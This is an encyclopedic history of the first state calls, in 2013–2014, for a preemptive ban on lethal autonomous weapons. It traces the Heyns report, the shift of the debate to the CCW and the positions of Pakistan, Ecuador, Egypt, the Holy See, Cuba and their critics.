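# The first state calls for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013–2014

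## How did autonomous weapons come before the United Nations?

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, while campaigners call them "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". States first debated them at the United Nations on 30 May 2013, in the Human Rights Council in Geneva, where Pakistan became the first state to call for an international ban. After a second Geneva meeting, in May 2014, campaigners listed Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Cuba as also calling for a ban. The call was for a preemptive ban, meaning a legally binding prohibition that states agree on before any army deploys the weapons.

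Autonomous weapons came before the UN through the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert on unlawful killings who reports to the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly. Philip Alston, who held the post until 2010, became interested in robots through his work on the American drone strikes of the 2000s. His successor, the South African law professor Christof Heyns, devoted a full report to autonomous weapons in 2013.

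### What counts as autonomous

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) defined "lethal autonomous robotics" as robotic systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. He took this definition from wording that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch both already accepted. He expected people to continue setting the machine's goals and switching it on and off, but no longer to choose the particular target. His use of "autonomous" did not imply free will or moral agency.

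Autonomous weapons differ from drones such as the Predator, which has no pilot aboard but is controlled by a person on the ground who picks the target and fires. In military jargon, that person is "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it, while a human "out of the loop" does not supervise it at all. Heyns doubted that a human on the loop could override the machine in practice, because robots often process information in nanoseconds and the supervisor may not have access to the data behind a choice of target. If nobody can use the override in time, the human is effectively out of the loop, and Heyns counted such weapons as autonomous.

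Existing air defences are harder to classify. The Phalanx system on American warships automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft, and a related land-based system destroys rockets and mortar rounds. Heyns listed both as having some degree of autonomy, but held that no state had deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. The United States disagreed, at least about the wording. Its delegate told the Human Rights Council that the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can run in a human-supervised autonomous mode, already met Heyns's basic definition and had been in service for decades. The campaigner Mary Wareham (2013) transcribed the debate, including this remark, in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*.

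Heyns distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, which work in structured and predictable surroundings. An autonomous machine can operate in open environments, where its behaviour may be impossible to predict. But the distinction is not sharp. In a 2010 United Nations report, Alston classed Israel's Harpy drone among weapons with a "man in the loop". Three years later, Heyns described it as an autonomous weapon that finds and destroys radar transmitters.

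### From Alston's report to the Campaign

Alston addressed that report to the General Assembly. To show that the matter was urgent, he noted that the American fleet of unmanned aircraft had grown from fewer than 50 in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008. In the armed systems then in use, he wrote, human beings still chose the target and fired. He expected supervision to weaken well before it disappeared, and cited research in which operators' performance fell by half, on average, when they controlled just two aircraft at once. Human rights organisations had mostly left the subject alone, which Alston put down partly to secrecy and partly to embarrassment about something that seemed like science fiction.

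Alston asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of officials, soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and scientists to consider safety standards, testing before deployment and recording equipment that would let investigators reconstruct a killing. The group could also consider the "fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. He did not propose a ban or even a moratorium, which is a temporary halt while states discuss the rules.

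The demand for a ban came from non-governmental organisations. Article 36, a British group, called for one in March 2012. On 19 October that year, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons, which some experts expected within 20 to 30 years, could never satisfy international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier must understand the person's intentions, which the two organisations held a robot could not do. They called for a treaty and national laws prohibiting the development, production and use of such weapons.

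Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, and sets approval procedures for developing and fielding autonomous weapons. Heyns praised it as a form of moratorium, although officials could lift the moratorium case by case.

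The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went public in London on 23 April 2013 with a steering committee of nine organisations. Several had worked for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, or for the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, became the coordinator. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) repeated the demand for a treaty. It also warned of arms races, in which governments would find it hard to give up the weapons once they had invested money in them and built doctrine around them.

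### What Heyns conceded, and what he objected to

Heyns's report appeared on the Human Rights Council's website three days after the London launch. He had consulted members of the Campaign while preparing it and shared many of their worries, but he gave much more weight to the opposing arguments than they did.

Heyns wrote that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or spite, and that they do not rape. They could also leave a digital trail that makes their attacks easier to investigate than a soldier's. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only when fired upon. Heyns also reported the argument that, if programmers could make robots obey the law better than people do, states might have a duty to use them. Armies were interested for other reasons, since autonomous systems react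 faster than humans and can keep operating behind enemy lines after losing their radio link.

Heyns's legal doubts centred on two rules. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and a machine following it would also have to recognise fighters who were wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Lawyers interpret it through ideas such as "common sense" and the judgement of a reasonable commander, which are difficult to turn into code. Heyns did not go as far on these points as *Losing Humanity* did. He thought a robot that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Because this objection depends on the circumstances, it supports restricting the weapon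 to certain uses better than it supports abolishing it.

Accountability troubled Heyns more. A robot cannot be held responsible for a crime, so someone else would have to be. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them, but a commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that test to work. There may be no one who understands how all of a robot's components interact. A victim who wanted to sue the manufacturer would probably have to do so from another country, with little money. Heyns suggested that states could assign responsibility in advance, split it between several people, or require recordings and a review of every lethal use. He argued that if none of this worked and nobody could be held responsible, using the weapon should be unlawful for that reason alone.

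He also feared that war would become easier to start. A government that risks none of its own soldiers faces less resistance at home, so total deaths could rise even if fewer people died in each conflict.

These objections could all weaken as the technology and the law improved, but Heyns raised another that would not. He asked whether it would still be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, whether enemy soldiers or civilians, if they complied with the law and saved lives overall. He wrote that the question reflects a belief that a human being must make the decision and take responsibility for each death, and that delegating the decision removes the moment in which a person might hesitate. Machines lack "morality and mortality", he argued, and so should not hold power over life and death. In his press statement of 30 May, reprinted in Wittes (2013), *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium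 on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, Heyns spoke of protecting "human dignity" as well as life.

If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill people, no level of technical competence can justify using the weapon. Heyns called this an "overriding consideration". It is also the hardest of the report's arguments to prove. The report offers little to persuade a reader who thinks that a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill suffers no extra wrong when a machine does the killing.

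### A pause, with the ban left open

Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium on lethal autonomous robotics. At a minimum, states would stop testing, making and assembling the weapons, acquiring them or transferring them to others, and deploying or using them. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework. The list did not include research or development, although campaigners wanted development banned too. Elsewhere in the report, Heyns acknowledged that the freedom of scientific study is a strong argument against regulating research.

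He also wanted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts from fields including law, robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel would have a year to assess the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate and propose the framework. He called on states to be more open about their weapons reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

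The report recommended a moratorium rather than a ban, and Heyns described it as "a call for pause". He set out the cases for prohibition and for lesser restrictions without choosing between them, and noted that restrictions might be difficult to write for machines built largely from civilian technology. But he put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy the weapons. The Campaign still backed the moratorium, as a first step towards the treaty it wanted.

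### Why the matter moved to the CCW

The Human Rights Council consists of 47 elected states. It can hear experts, commission studies and pass resolutions urging governments to act, but it does not negotiate weapons treaties. States do that under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons, such as Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers. The convention had 117 parties in November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. They decide by consensus, so in practice one state can block a proposal.

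Twenty states spoke about the weapons on 30 May, and several told Heyns that the Council was the wrong forum for the subject. The United States said it went beyond the Council's "core expertise" and wanted a forum centred on humanitarian law that included military specialists and states that had such systems or were considering them. Britain and the European Union also preferred another forum, and Austria liked the idea of an expert panel but did not think the Council should set it up. Only France and Brazil suggested the CCW. France argued that the CCW would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military knowledge, and the states whose agreement would make any new rules universal. Brazil also wanted the Council to keep studying the question from a human rights perspective.

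There was a reasonable case for the move, since a ban without the major military powers would leave out the states most likely to build the weapons. But the consensus rule gave each of those powers a veto. The move also narrowed the subject to war, although Heyns had warned that governments might use autonomous weapons against demonstrators or domestic opponents. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints a 2016 passage in which he returned to this concern, arguing that other UN bodies do not play the Council's role in domestic law enforcement, so there would be a "protection gap" if the Council dropped the matter.

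France did the most to bring about this change. Its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, would chair the CCW's annual meeting that November. In October, he proposed to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "an appropriate disarmament forum" take up the weapons, and sixteen states supported using the CCW (Wareham 2014, *Report on Activities*). Just before the decision, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to allow five days of talks instead of three and to return a year later ready to open negotiations. It hoped for a sixth protocol that would ban the weapons outright.

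On 15 November 2013 the parties agreed, without objection, to hold an informal meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The experts would discuss questions about "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair would report back under his own responsibility, so his report would not commit any government. The mandate did not include a moratorium or an instruction to negotiate.

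## Which states called for a ban, and what did each ask for?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots kept a dated list of states calling for a ban. Its *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) dates Pakistan's call to 30 May 2013, those of Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See to 13 May 2014, and Cuba's to 16 May 2014. Nothing in the surviving record suggests that any of the five made its call earlier. They asked for different things, however, and the Holy See did not use the word "ban".

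### The Human Rights Council, 30 May 2013

Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, spoke twice that morning, once for the 56 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) and once for her own government. In the national statement, she said states needed to "move beyond national moratoria" and should "consider a ban on the use" of lethal autonomous robotics.

Aftab asked states only to consider a ban on using the weapons. She did not ask them to outlaw development or production, or to open negotiations. Her precedent was Protocol IV, which she described as prohibiting the use of lasers designed to blind, and she wanted the same kind of restriction for autonomous weapons. But she wanted states to act at the earliest possible stage of the weapons' development, because experience with drones had shown her government how hard it is to restrict a weapon already in service.

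The press made the request sound firmer. *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), an agency story in The Express Tribune, reports that Aftab asked for a "complete ban". Wareham's transcript of the UN's video recording doesn't include the word "complete". Wareham noticed that Aftab left out a phrase from Pakistan's written text when she spoke, so the agency may have worked from that text.

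Aftab's statement for the OIC did not recommend a ban. She agreed with Heyns that states should act before the technology overtook them, then asked him whether national moratoria would be enough or whether an international process "with a view to ban the use" was necessary. Her question suggests support for a ban, but it is not enough to show that 56 governments called for one. Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, all members of the organisation, asked for less in their own statements.

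Three more of the states in this history spoke: Cuba, Egypt and Ecuador. Cuba's delegate, Vilma Thomas Ramirez, supported Heyns's moratorium until an international conference could settle the law. This was a late addition, as Cuba's written statement did not mention a moratorium. Much of her speech discussed drones and "selective killings" together with autonomous weapons. Egypt called Heyns's report an "eye-opener" and invited further study. Ecuador spoke about reforming its courts and making femicide a crime, according to UN Geneva's press summary, which records nothing from it on autonomous weapons. The Holy See did not speak, although it had sent someone to the Campaign's briefing two days before.

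Other delegations made a range of milder requests. Sierra Leone endorsed both the moratorium and Heyns's expert panel. Algeria asked what regulation might be added to a moratorium, Morocco wanted a code of conduct, and Austria asked whether ethical guidelines would help. China thought the subject needed more study. Britain said it had no plans to support a ban.

The opening paragraphs of UN Geneva's press summary reported that "several delegations" had recommended banning the weapons before it became too difficult to restrict their use, but Pakistan is the only state that recommends prohibition in the speaker-by-speaker entries. The OIC's entry leaves out even Aftab's question about a ban.

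Perhaps the writer was also counting non-governmental speakers. Beatrice Fihn, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked for a comprehensive ban, and the International Association of Democratic Lawyers wanted the weapons outlawed "under any circumstances". Or the writer may have mistaken the OIC's question for a recommendation. If "several delegations" meant several states, it was almost certainly a mistake. The Campaign's *Consensus* (2013) lists only Pakistan as a state supporting a ban, and the Campaign had a strong incentive to find more.

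### Did anyone else ask before May 2014?

Pakistan, Egypt and Ecuador spoke about the weapons that October in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. None used the word "ban" in the extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013). Egypt wanted regulations in place before anyone developed or deployed the weapons, and Ecuador wanted a deeper debate.

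Pakistan itself had softened its language. On 16 October it proposed bringing the development and use of drones and autonomous weapons under "international regulation". On 29 October it warned the states that owned such weapons that they too would become vulnerable unless an international regime curtailed production "forthwith". The second statement covered production, which Aftab's request in May had not. But curtailing production could mean limiting it or ending it, and Pakistan was again speaking of drones and autonomous weapons together.

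Costa Rica came closer to asking for a ban that month than any of the five. It called on states to consider national moratoria on development, production and use, and to "discuss eventual prohibition". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not count this as a call for a ban, and dates Costa Rica's call to April 2016. The request differed little from Pakistan's, which had asked states to consider a ban, except that Pakistan had said moratoria were not enough. Costa Rica was willing to begin with moratoria and leave prohibition for later.

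At the CCW's annual meeting in November, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, took up the subject for the first time. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) argued that programmed systems cannot make moral judgements about life and death, and supported the French proposal for talks. He spent most of the speech on drones and did not ask for a ban on either weapon.

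Pakistan, Cuba and Ecuador are also on the list of speakers in *2013 Meeting of States Parties* (2013), by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The list does not include Egypt, which was not a party to the convention. The Campaign addressed the same meeting and would have had good reason to announce a second or third supporter, but it dated Cuba's and Ecuador's calls to the following May. Pakistan therefore seems to have been the only state calling for a ban for almost a year.

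### The experts' meeting, 13–16 May 2014

Ecuador spoke first of the thirty countries that made opening statements on 13 May. According to Wareham's summary, it asked for an international protocol prohibiting the design and use of autonomous weapons, to stop their development.

Pakistan spoke third and asked for much more than it had a year earlier. It now wanted a preemptive ban in a new protocol to the CCW. On the last day, its delegate added that all states should immediately declare a moratorium on development and use, and that formal talks should begin on a legally binding instrument. Pakistan did not expect a single meeting to produce a solution, but it wanted to avoid "endless discussions".

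Many delegations were becoming more receptive to the idea of meaningful human control, under which a person must exercise real judgement over each attack. Pakistan found the idea vague and would not accept it as an alternative to prohibition.

Egypt wanted the CCW's work to lead to a prohibition, with a moratorium while states considered the subject. According to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Egypt proposed to prohibit acquisition, research and development, testing, deployment, transfer and use. This was the longest list from any of the five states, and it went beyond Heyns's moratorium, which did not cover research and development. Egypt had not joined the CCW itself when it urged the parties to add a prohibition.

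Cuba, which made no opening statement, used the closing session on 16 May to ask for a legally binding framework to prohibit the weapons before anyone used them. It said the time was right and that the money going into autonomous weapons should be used to benefit humankind instead.

A news report soon after the meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, named the same five states as the Campaign did. The details of what they wanted are less secure than the names. Wareham described her country summaries as thumbnails, so a state may have mentioned a moratorium or a further activity that she did not write down. With that caution, these were their terms:

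| State | Date and forum | What the ban would cover | Instrument | Interim moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 30 May 2013, Human Rights Council | Use | None specified; Protocol IV as precedent | Wanted to go beyond national moratoria |
| Pakistan | 13 and 16 May 2014, CCW experts' meeting | The weapons in general; no list of activities recorded | New CCW protocol | Yes, on development and use |
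| Ecuador | 13 May 2014, CCW experts' meeting | Design and use, so as to stop development | International protocol | None recorded |
| Egypt | 13 May 2014, CCW experts' meeting | Acquisition, research and development, testing, deployment, transfer and use | Prohibition as the outcome of the CCW process | Yes |
| Holy See | 13 May 2014, CCW experts' meeting | No activities listed; humans must take part in decisions to kill | None specified; Protocol IV as precedent | None |
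| Cuba | 16 May 2014, CCW experts' meeting | The weapons in general, before their first use | Legally binding framework | None recorded; supported Heyns's in 2013 |

Pakistan's 2013 wording would have banned only the use of autonomous weapons, so an army could still have designed, bought and stockpiled them. Egypt's terms would have banned research as well.

The five also disagreed, or had not decided, about whether the ban should be a CCW protocol or a separate treaty. Pakistan wanted a protocol and Egypt looked to the CCW process. Cuba's "framework" could have been either. The choice mattered because only a protocol would be subject to the CCW's consensus rule.

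### Did the Holy See call for a ban?

Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) reproduces Tomasi's speech of 13 May in full. In it, he uses no form of "ban" or "prohibit" except the word "Prohibitions" in the convention's official title, and he does not propose a moratorium.

His central point was that even machines that complied with the law of war could not replace humans in decisions over life and death, and that humans "must not be taken out of the loop". He said that compassion and insight belong in such decisions and that nobody can program them. Like Heyns's moral objection, this one would remain even if the engineering improved.

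Tomasi was much less definite about what states should do, and did not say which activities they should outlaw or what kind of agreement they should write. He wanted a multilateral approach to "questioning the development and implementation" of the weapons. He said that, as with the protocol on blinding lasers, it was "imperative to act" before the technology progressed and spread. He closed by asking delegates to recognise several points, including that human involvement is essential in lethal decisions and that developing the weapons would lead to their proliferation.

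The Campaign understandably took this as a call for a ban. If a machine may never make the decision to kill, and states should act as they did over blinding lasers, which they banned, then he probably had a prohibition in mind.

But Tomasi's words would also fit a rule requiring human involvement in every attack, which a state could support without endorsing a treaty to ban a class of weapons. Germany told the same meeting that "we cannot take humans out of the loop". Sweden said that humans should never be out of it. The Campaign counted neither country as calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch later wrote that banning fully autonomous weapons means prohibiting systems without meaningful human control, and by that definition the two positions are nearly the same. Counting the Holy See but not Germany would then be hard to justify if Tomasi had not also demanded early action and cited Protocol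 IV as an example.

The Campaign also seems to have read at least one other speaker generously. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN Office at Geneva, told the opening session that delegates could take "pre-emptive action" to keep the decision to end life under human control. When Møller later published an article, Wareham wrote that he had "again" called for a preemptive ban, though the words she quotes from his speech do not call for one.

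The Campaign's reading is a reasonable account of what Tomasi wanted. But Wareham also wrote that all five states "explicitly" called for a ban, which is wrong for the Holy See. Human Rights Watch also accepts the May 2014 date, but it ranks Egypt as the third country to call for a ban, even though Tomasi spoke nine places before Egypt. The ranking may simply follow the Campaign's list, which puts the three states dated 13 May in alphabetical order.

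It is unclear when the Holy See first explicitly asked for a ban. Tomasi did not do so at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014, so an explicit call at the CCW probably came in 2015 or later. The Holy See gave the CCW a ten-page paper in April 2015, but Human Rights Watch describes it as a statement of ethical objections and does not date the Holy See's support for a ban from it.

### Austria's freeze

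Austria, the first speaker in the closing session on 16 May, asked states to freeze their current programmes and not to start new ones. It also said that weapons without meaningful human control violate international humanitarian law. The Campaign did not add Austria to its list, and Human Rights Watch dates the country's call for a ban to April 2018.

Leaving Austria off the list was consistent, because a freeze, like a moratorium, does not settle what happens when it ends. Pakistan and Egypt wanted a moratorium as a step towards a prohibition, but Austria did not say what should follow its freeze. Sierra Leone, which had endorsed Heyns's moratorium in 2013, was not on the list either. India told the experts' meeting that one approach would be to consider a ban or moratorium, but did not ask for one.

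The list is a good guide to which governments favoured prohibition as the goal, but it doesn't reliably show how much they wanted to stop or how soon. Austria's proposal would have halted work in weapons laboratories at once, while Tomasi's speech contained nothing so concrete.

### The meeting of November 2014

The parties to the CCW met again in Geneva that November to decide whether to continue the talks. *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2014) reports that "a handful of countries" renewed their calls for a preemptive ban, but does not name them.

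The Campaign added no state to its list between May 2014 and April 2015, so any renewed calls should have come from the original five. Ecuador and Egypt are not among the speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* (2014). The Holy See spoke on 13 November, but Tomasi (2014), in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, said that it had given its position in May and that he would not repeat it. He hoped that deeper reflection would eventually lead states to enact the "indispensable measures", but did not say what those were. His only firm request was for a renewed mandate that would preserve an official record of the statements and debates.

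That leaves only two states, Cuba and Pakistan. Both supported further informal meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* (2014). Pakistan had asked for more in May, when it wanted formal talks on a binding instrument. Cuba also called for a new legally binding protocol, but the one it described was on military drones.

By then, three of the five states (Cuba, Pakistan and the Holy See) were also arguing, along with Palestine, that the talks on autonomous weapons should not crowd out discussion of the armed drones already in use. Cuban and Palestinian delegates suggested that American and Israeli drones already counted as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Britain replied, in effect, that the talks did not concern existing weapons. The parties agreed to hold up to five more days of informal talks in April 2015, again without a mandate to negotiate.

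## Why ban a weapon that did not yet exist, and what did other states answer?

Soon after the experts' meeting of May 2014, Pakistan summed up its case to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties. According to UN Geneva (2014), Pakistan said autonomous weapons would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable as well as destabilizing". Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Cuba made many of the same arguments.

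Few governments defended the weapons. At the experts' meeting, only the Czech Republic and Israel called them desirable, according to Wareham, and no state said it was developing them. Most opposition to a ban came from states that thought it was too early to decide or that existing law was sufficient. Wareham's account relies on campaigners' notes, so the wording of some replies may be inexact.

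### Acting before the weapon exists

All five states wanted governments to act before anyone used the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt's delegate, Walid Abdelnasser, said experience had shown that it was best to ban an excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapon before it was deployed. Pakistan, Ecuador and the Holy See all cited Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, as proof that states could do this.

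Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, brought experts together between 1989 and 1991 to study the weapons. Several armies were working on such lasers, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy in September 1995, and the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV in Vienna the following month.

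The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it does not forbid them to develop or make such lasers. It also does not cover blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally. Protocol IV is therefore a good precedent for the ban on use that Pakistan requested in 2013, but a weaker one for Ecuador's proposed ban on design or Egypt's proposed ban on research. It still shows that states working on a weapon will sometimes agree to give it up before using it in war.

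The Czech Republic told the experts' meeting that autonomous weapons were "nothing like blinding lasers". It asked whether states knew enough about these future weapons to say what they wanted to regulate, limit or ban. A blinding laser is one kind of device that causes one recognisable injury, whereas autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, and engineers could add it to a missile, a tank or a boat. The Czech delegation was willing to consider narrower prohibitions, however, and could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop, as long as automated defences against aircraft remained legal.

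Spain thought even a moratorium would be premature until states had agreed on what it covered. The United States also called talk of a ban premature and said it would be "imprudent if not impossible" to define the weapons yet. Together, these positions made it hard to begin discussing a ban, because that required a definition and the United States thought it was too early to write one.

Human Rights Watch answered at the next experts' meeting, in April 2015, that negotiators always settle definitions last, because that is when they decide what to include and what to leave out. This is a good reply to the American objection but a less convincing one to Spain's, because a moratorium takes effect before negotiations end, and governments need to know by then which work to stop.

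France opposed a moratorium because it would hamper civilian research that uses the same technology, according to *Humanitarian arms control*, a yearbook chapter by Vincent Boulanin and Lina Grip for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The chapter presents the French and Spanish objections as replies to Austria's proposed freeze, but the statements it cites date from 13 May, three days before Austria made its proposal. France and Spain were more likely responding to Heyns's call for a moratorium.

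Some autonomous weapons also already existed, as the United States had pointed out in 2013. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement to the experts' meeting, treats some systems in service as autonomous, although armies tightly limited their tasks and surroundings. If the ban's definition included those systems, the ban would no longer be preemptive, and states would have to give up defences they relied on.

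### Could a machine obey the law of war?

Pakistan said that nobody could program the weapons to comply with international humanitarian law. Cuba was less absolute and spoke of "serious concerns". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said that after decades of research engineers still had no reliable way to make a machine follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. He chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Experts at the ICRC's meeting in March had heard much the same and were told that the problem was unlikely to be solved in the foreseeable future.

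Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the best-known scientific advocate of the weapons, debated Sharkey in front of the delegates. He called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and expected well-designed robots to behave more ethically than soldiers and so save civilian lives. He considered a ban premature, but said that states should not deploy the weapons unless they could comply with the law. He was more willing to pause than Spain or France, and supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

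Arkin was making a prediction about machines that nobody had built, and so was Pakistan when it said that no machine could comply. Israel said that developments 10 to 30 years ahead were hard to foresee, so it was "unfounded" to claim that autonomous weapons could never reach certain capabilities.

In May 2013, Britain was the only state to openly oppose a ban, saying that existing rules were sufficient. Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* quotes the group's director, Thomas Nash, who called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" because Britain had held no public or parliamentary debate on the weapons. A year later, Britain argued that if a weapon could not comply with humanitarian law, its unrestricted use would already be illegal, but an army might still use it lawfully under close human oversight where no civilians were present. It added that the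 technology "may never be" good enough for more than that, and that Britain had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons.

Israel similarly suggested that an operator could restrict a weapon to a particular territory, task or type of target, and program it to wait for instructions when the situation was unclear. These replies seriously weaken the legal case for a total ban, which requires that no use of the weapon could be lawful. Heather Roff of ICRAC objected that there were no truly unoccupied spaces, but this shows only that lawful uses would be rarer than Britain supposed.

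Australia pointed to the weapons reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires and said it carried them out for every new weapon. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, told the meeting that existing law was strong enough to make a ban unnecessary and recommended that governments share best practices for reviews.

Pakistan replied that reviews were unilateral, while the problem needed a multilateral solution. Each government judges its own weapons by its own standards, usually in private. Australia inadvertently supported this point by asking whether one state might consider a system autonomous while another did not. India doubted that reviews would be enough, because governments had agreed on the wording of Article 36 when humans were central to the use of force. The ICRC asked how a state could test a weapon whose behaviour it could not predict.

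The duty to review also binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan had not ratified it, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Pakistan was right that separate reviews do not amount to a common rule, but a common rule need not be a ban. Governments could have agreed on shared testing standards, and Switzerland and the Netherlands both wanted to discuss greater transparency.

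### Who would answer for an unlawful killing?

Pakistan and the Holy See warned of an "accountability vacuum". Tomasi argued that delegating the decision to a machine would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for violations. Ecuador asked who would be responsible for war crimes.

Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at the University of Giessen, considered this mainly a matter of command and control rather than a technical problem. He saw the launch of the attack as the decisive moment and held that a programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would still be subject to humanitarian and criminal law. ICRAC objected that Marauhn was treating the launch as the final human decision about the attack, even though the weapon was meant to take over later decisions.

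Marauhn's approach works well when a commander sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians. It works less well when the commander had good reason to trust the weapon and it killed civilians anyway, because a criminal conviction usually requires proof that the accused intended the harm or knowingly risked it. Australia asked about guided weapons, which already sometimes behave unexpectedly and miss their targets. There may be nobody to convict in those cases either, and states do not ban guided weapons for that reason. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore have to argue that such accidents would be more frequent or harder to foresee.

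Sweden held that states are legally responsible for the weapons they use, however many people and machines share the decision. This lets an injured state hold the responsible state to account, but it does not put any individual on trial. *Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch published in April 2015, concluded that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability under criminal and civil law. If that is correct, it is a strong reason to change the law. States could ban the weapons, or they could name a responsible person before each deployment, much as Heyns had suggested.

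### What if the machine obeyed the law?

The Holy See's main objection applied even to a weapon that obeyed the law of war. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a weapon's actions within that law. Tomasi used the same phrase in his speech, which Vatican Radio published, and said that such software would not be sufficient even if it worked. He cited studies of soldiers which, he said, showed that people are innately averse to killing and that this aversion sometimes leads to compassion in war. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but seldom requires it, so a person can show mercy in cases where a machine that obeyed the law would still fire.

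Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, argued by contrast that only human beings can be inhumane and, like Heyns, pointed out that machines do not rape. Roff replied that rape in war is often state policy, so replacing soldiers with machines would not necessarily remove the cause. Tomasi himself accepted that people apply compassion imperfectly in the heat of war. Neither side gave the meeting figures on how often soldiers show mercy compared with how often they commit atrocities, though this is partly a factual question.

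The United States objected to the idea that machines make decisions. The American delegation said that a weapon matches the information it receives against criteria set by people, and that the people who deploy it remain responsible for doing so legally and ethically. The delegation also asked how the ethics would change if autonomy reduced civilian casualties.

This is a fair description of how the software works. But under the American account a person decides on a category of targets, whereas Tomasi wanted a person to decide about each human life. Someone could set the criteria correctly without considering the individual whom the weapon later kills. Artillery crews also regularly fire at positions without knowing who is there, and Tomasi did not explain why an autonomous weapon would be worse.

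Delegates also argued over whether morality could make a weapon illegal. Several treaties contain the Martens Clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" continue to protect people where no specific rule applies. Heyns, speaking in a personal capacity, said autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of situation the clause exists for. The United States answered that the clause does not prohibit any weapon, and that the law could not change every time public opinion did. The ICRC pointed out that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Even on the ICRC's reading, someone would have to show what the public conscience demanded, which was difficult when only five governments had called for a ban.

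### Easier wars, and Pakistan's experience of drones

Pakistan expected autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for going to war and lead to "one-sided killing". It also warned of an arms race, and said countries facing the weapons might respond with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Pakistan keeps its own nuclear arsenal largely for a similar reason, to deter India, whose conventional forces are bigger.

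Tomasi shared Heyns's worry that war would become easier to start, and he also expected the weapons to spread. He said that small states and armed groups probably could not develop them but could copy them once larger states had. He added that, from crossbows to drones, the inventors' advantage had always been temporary.

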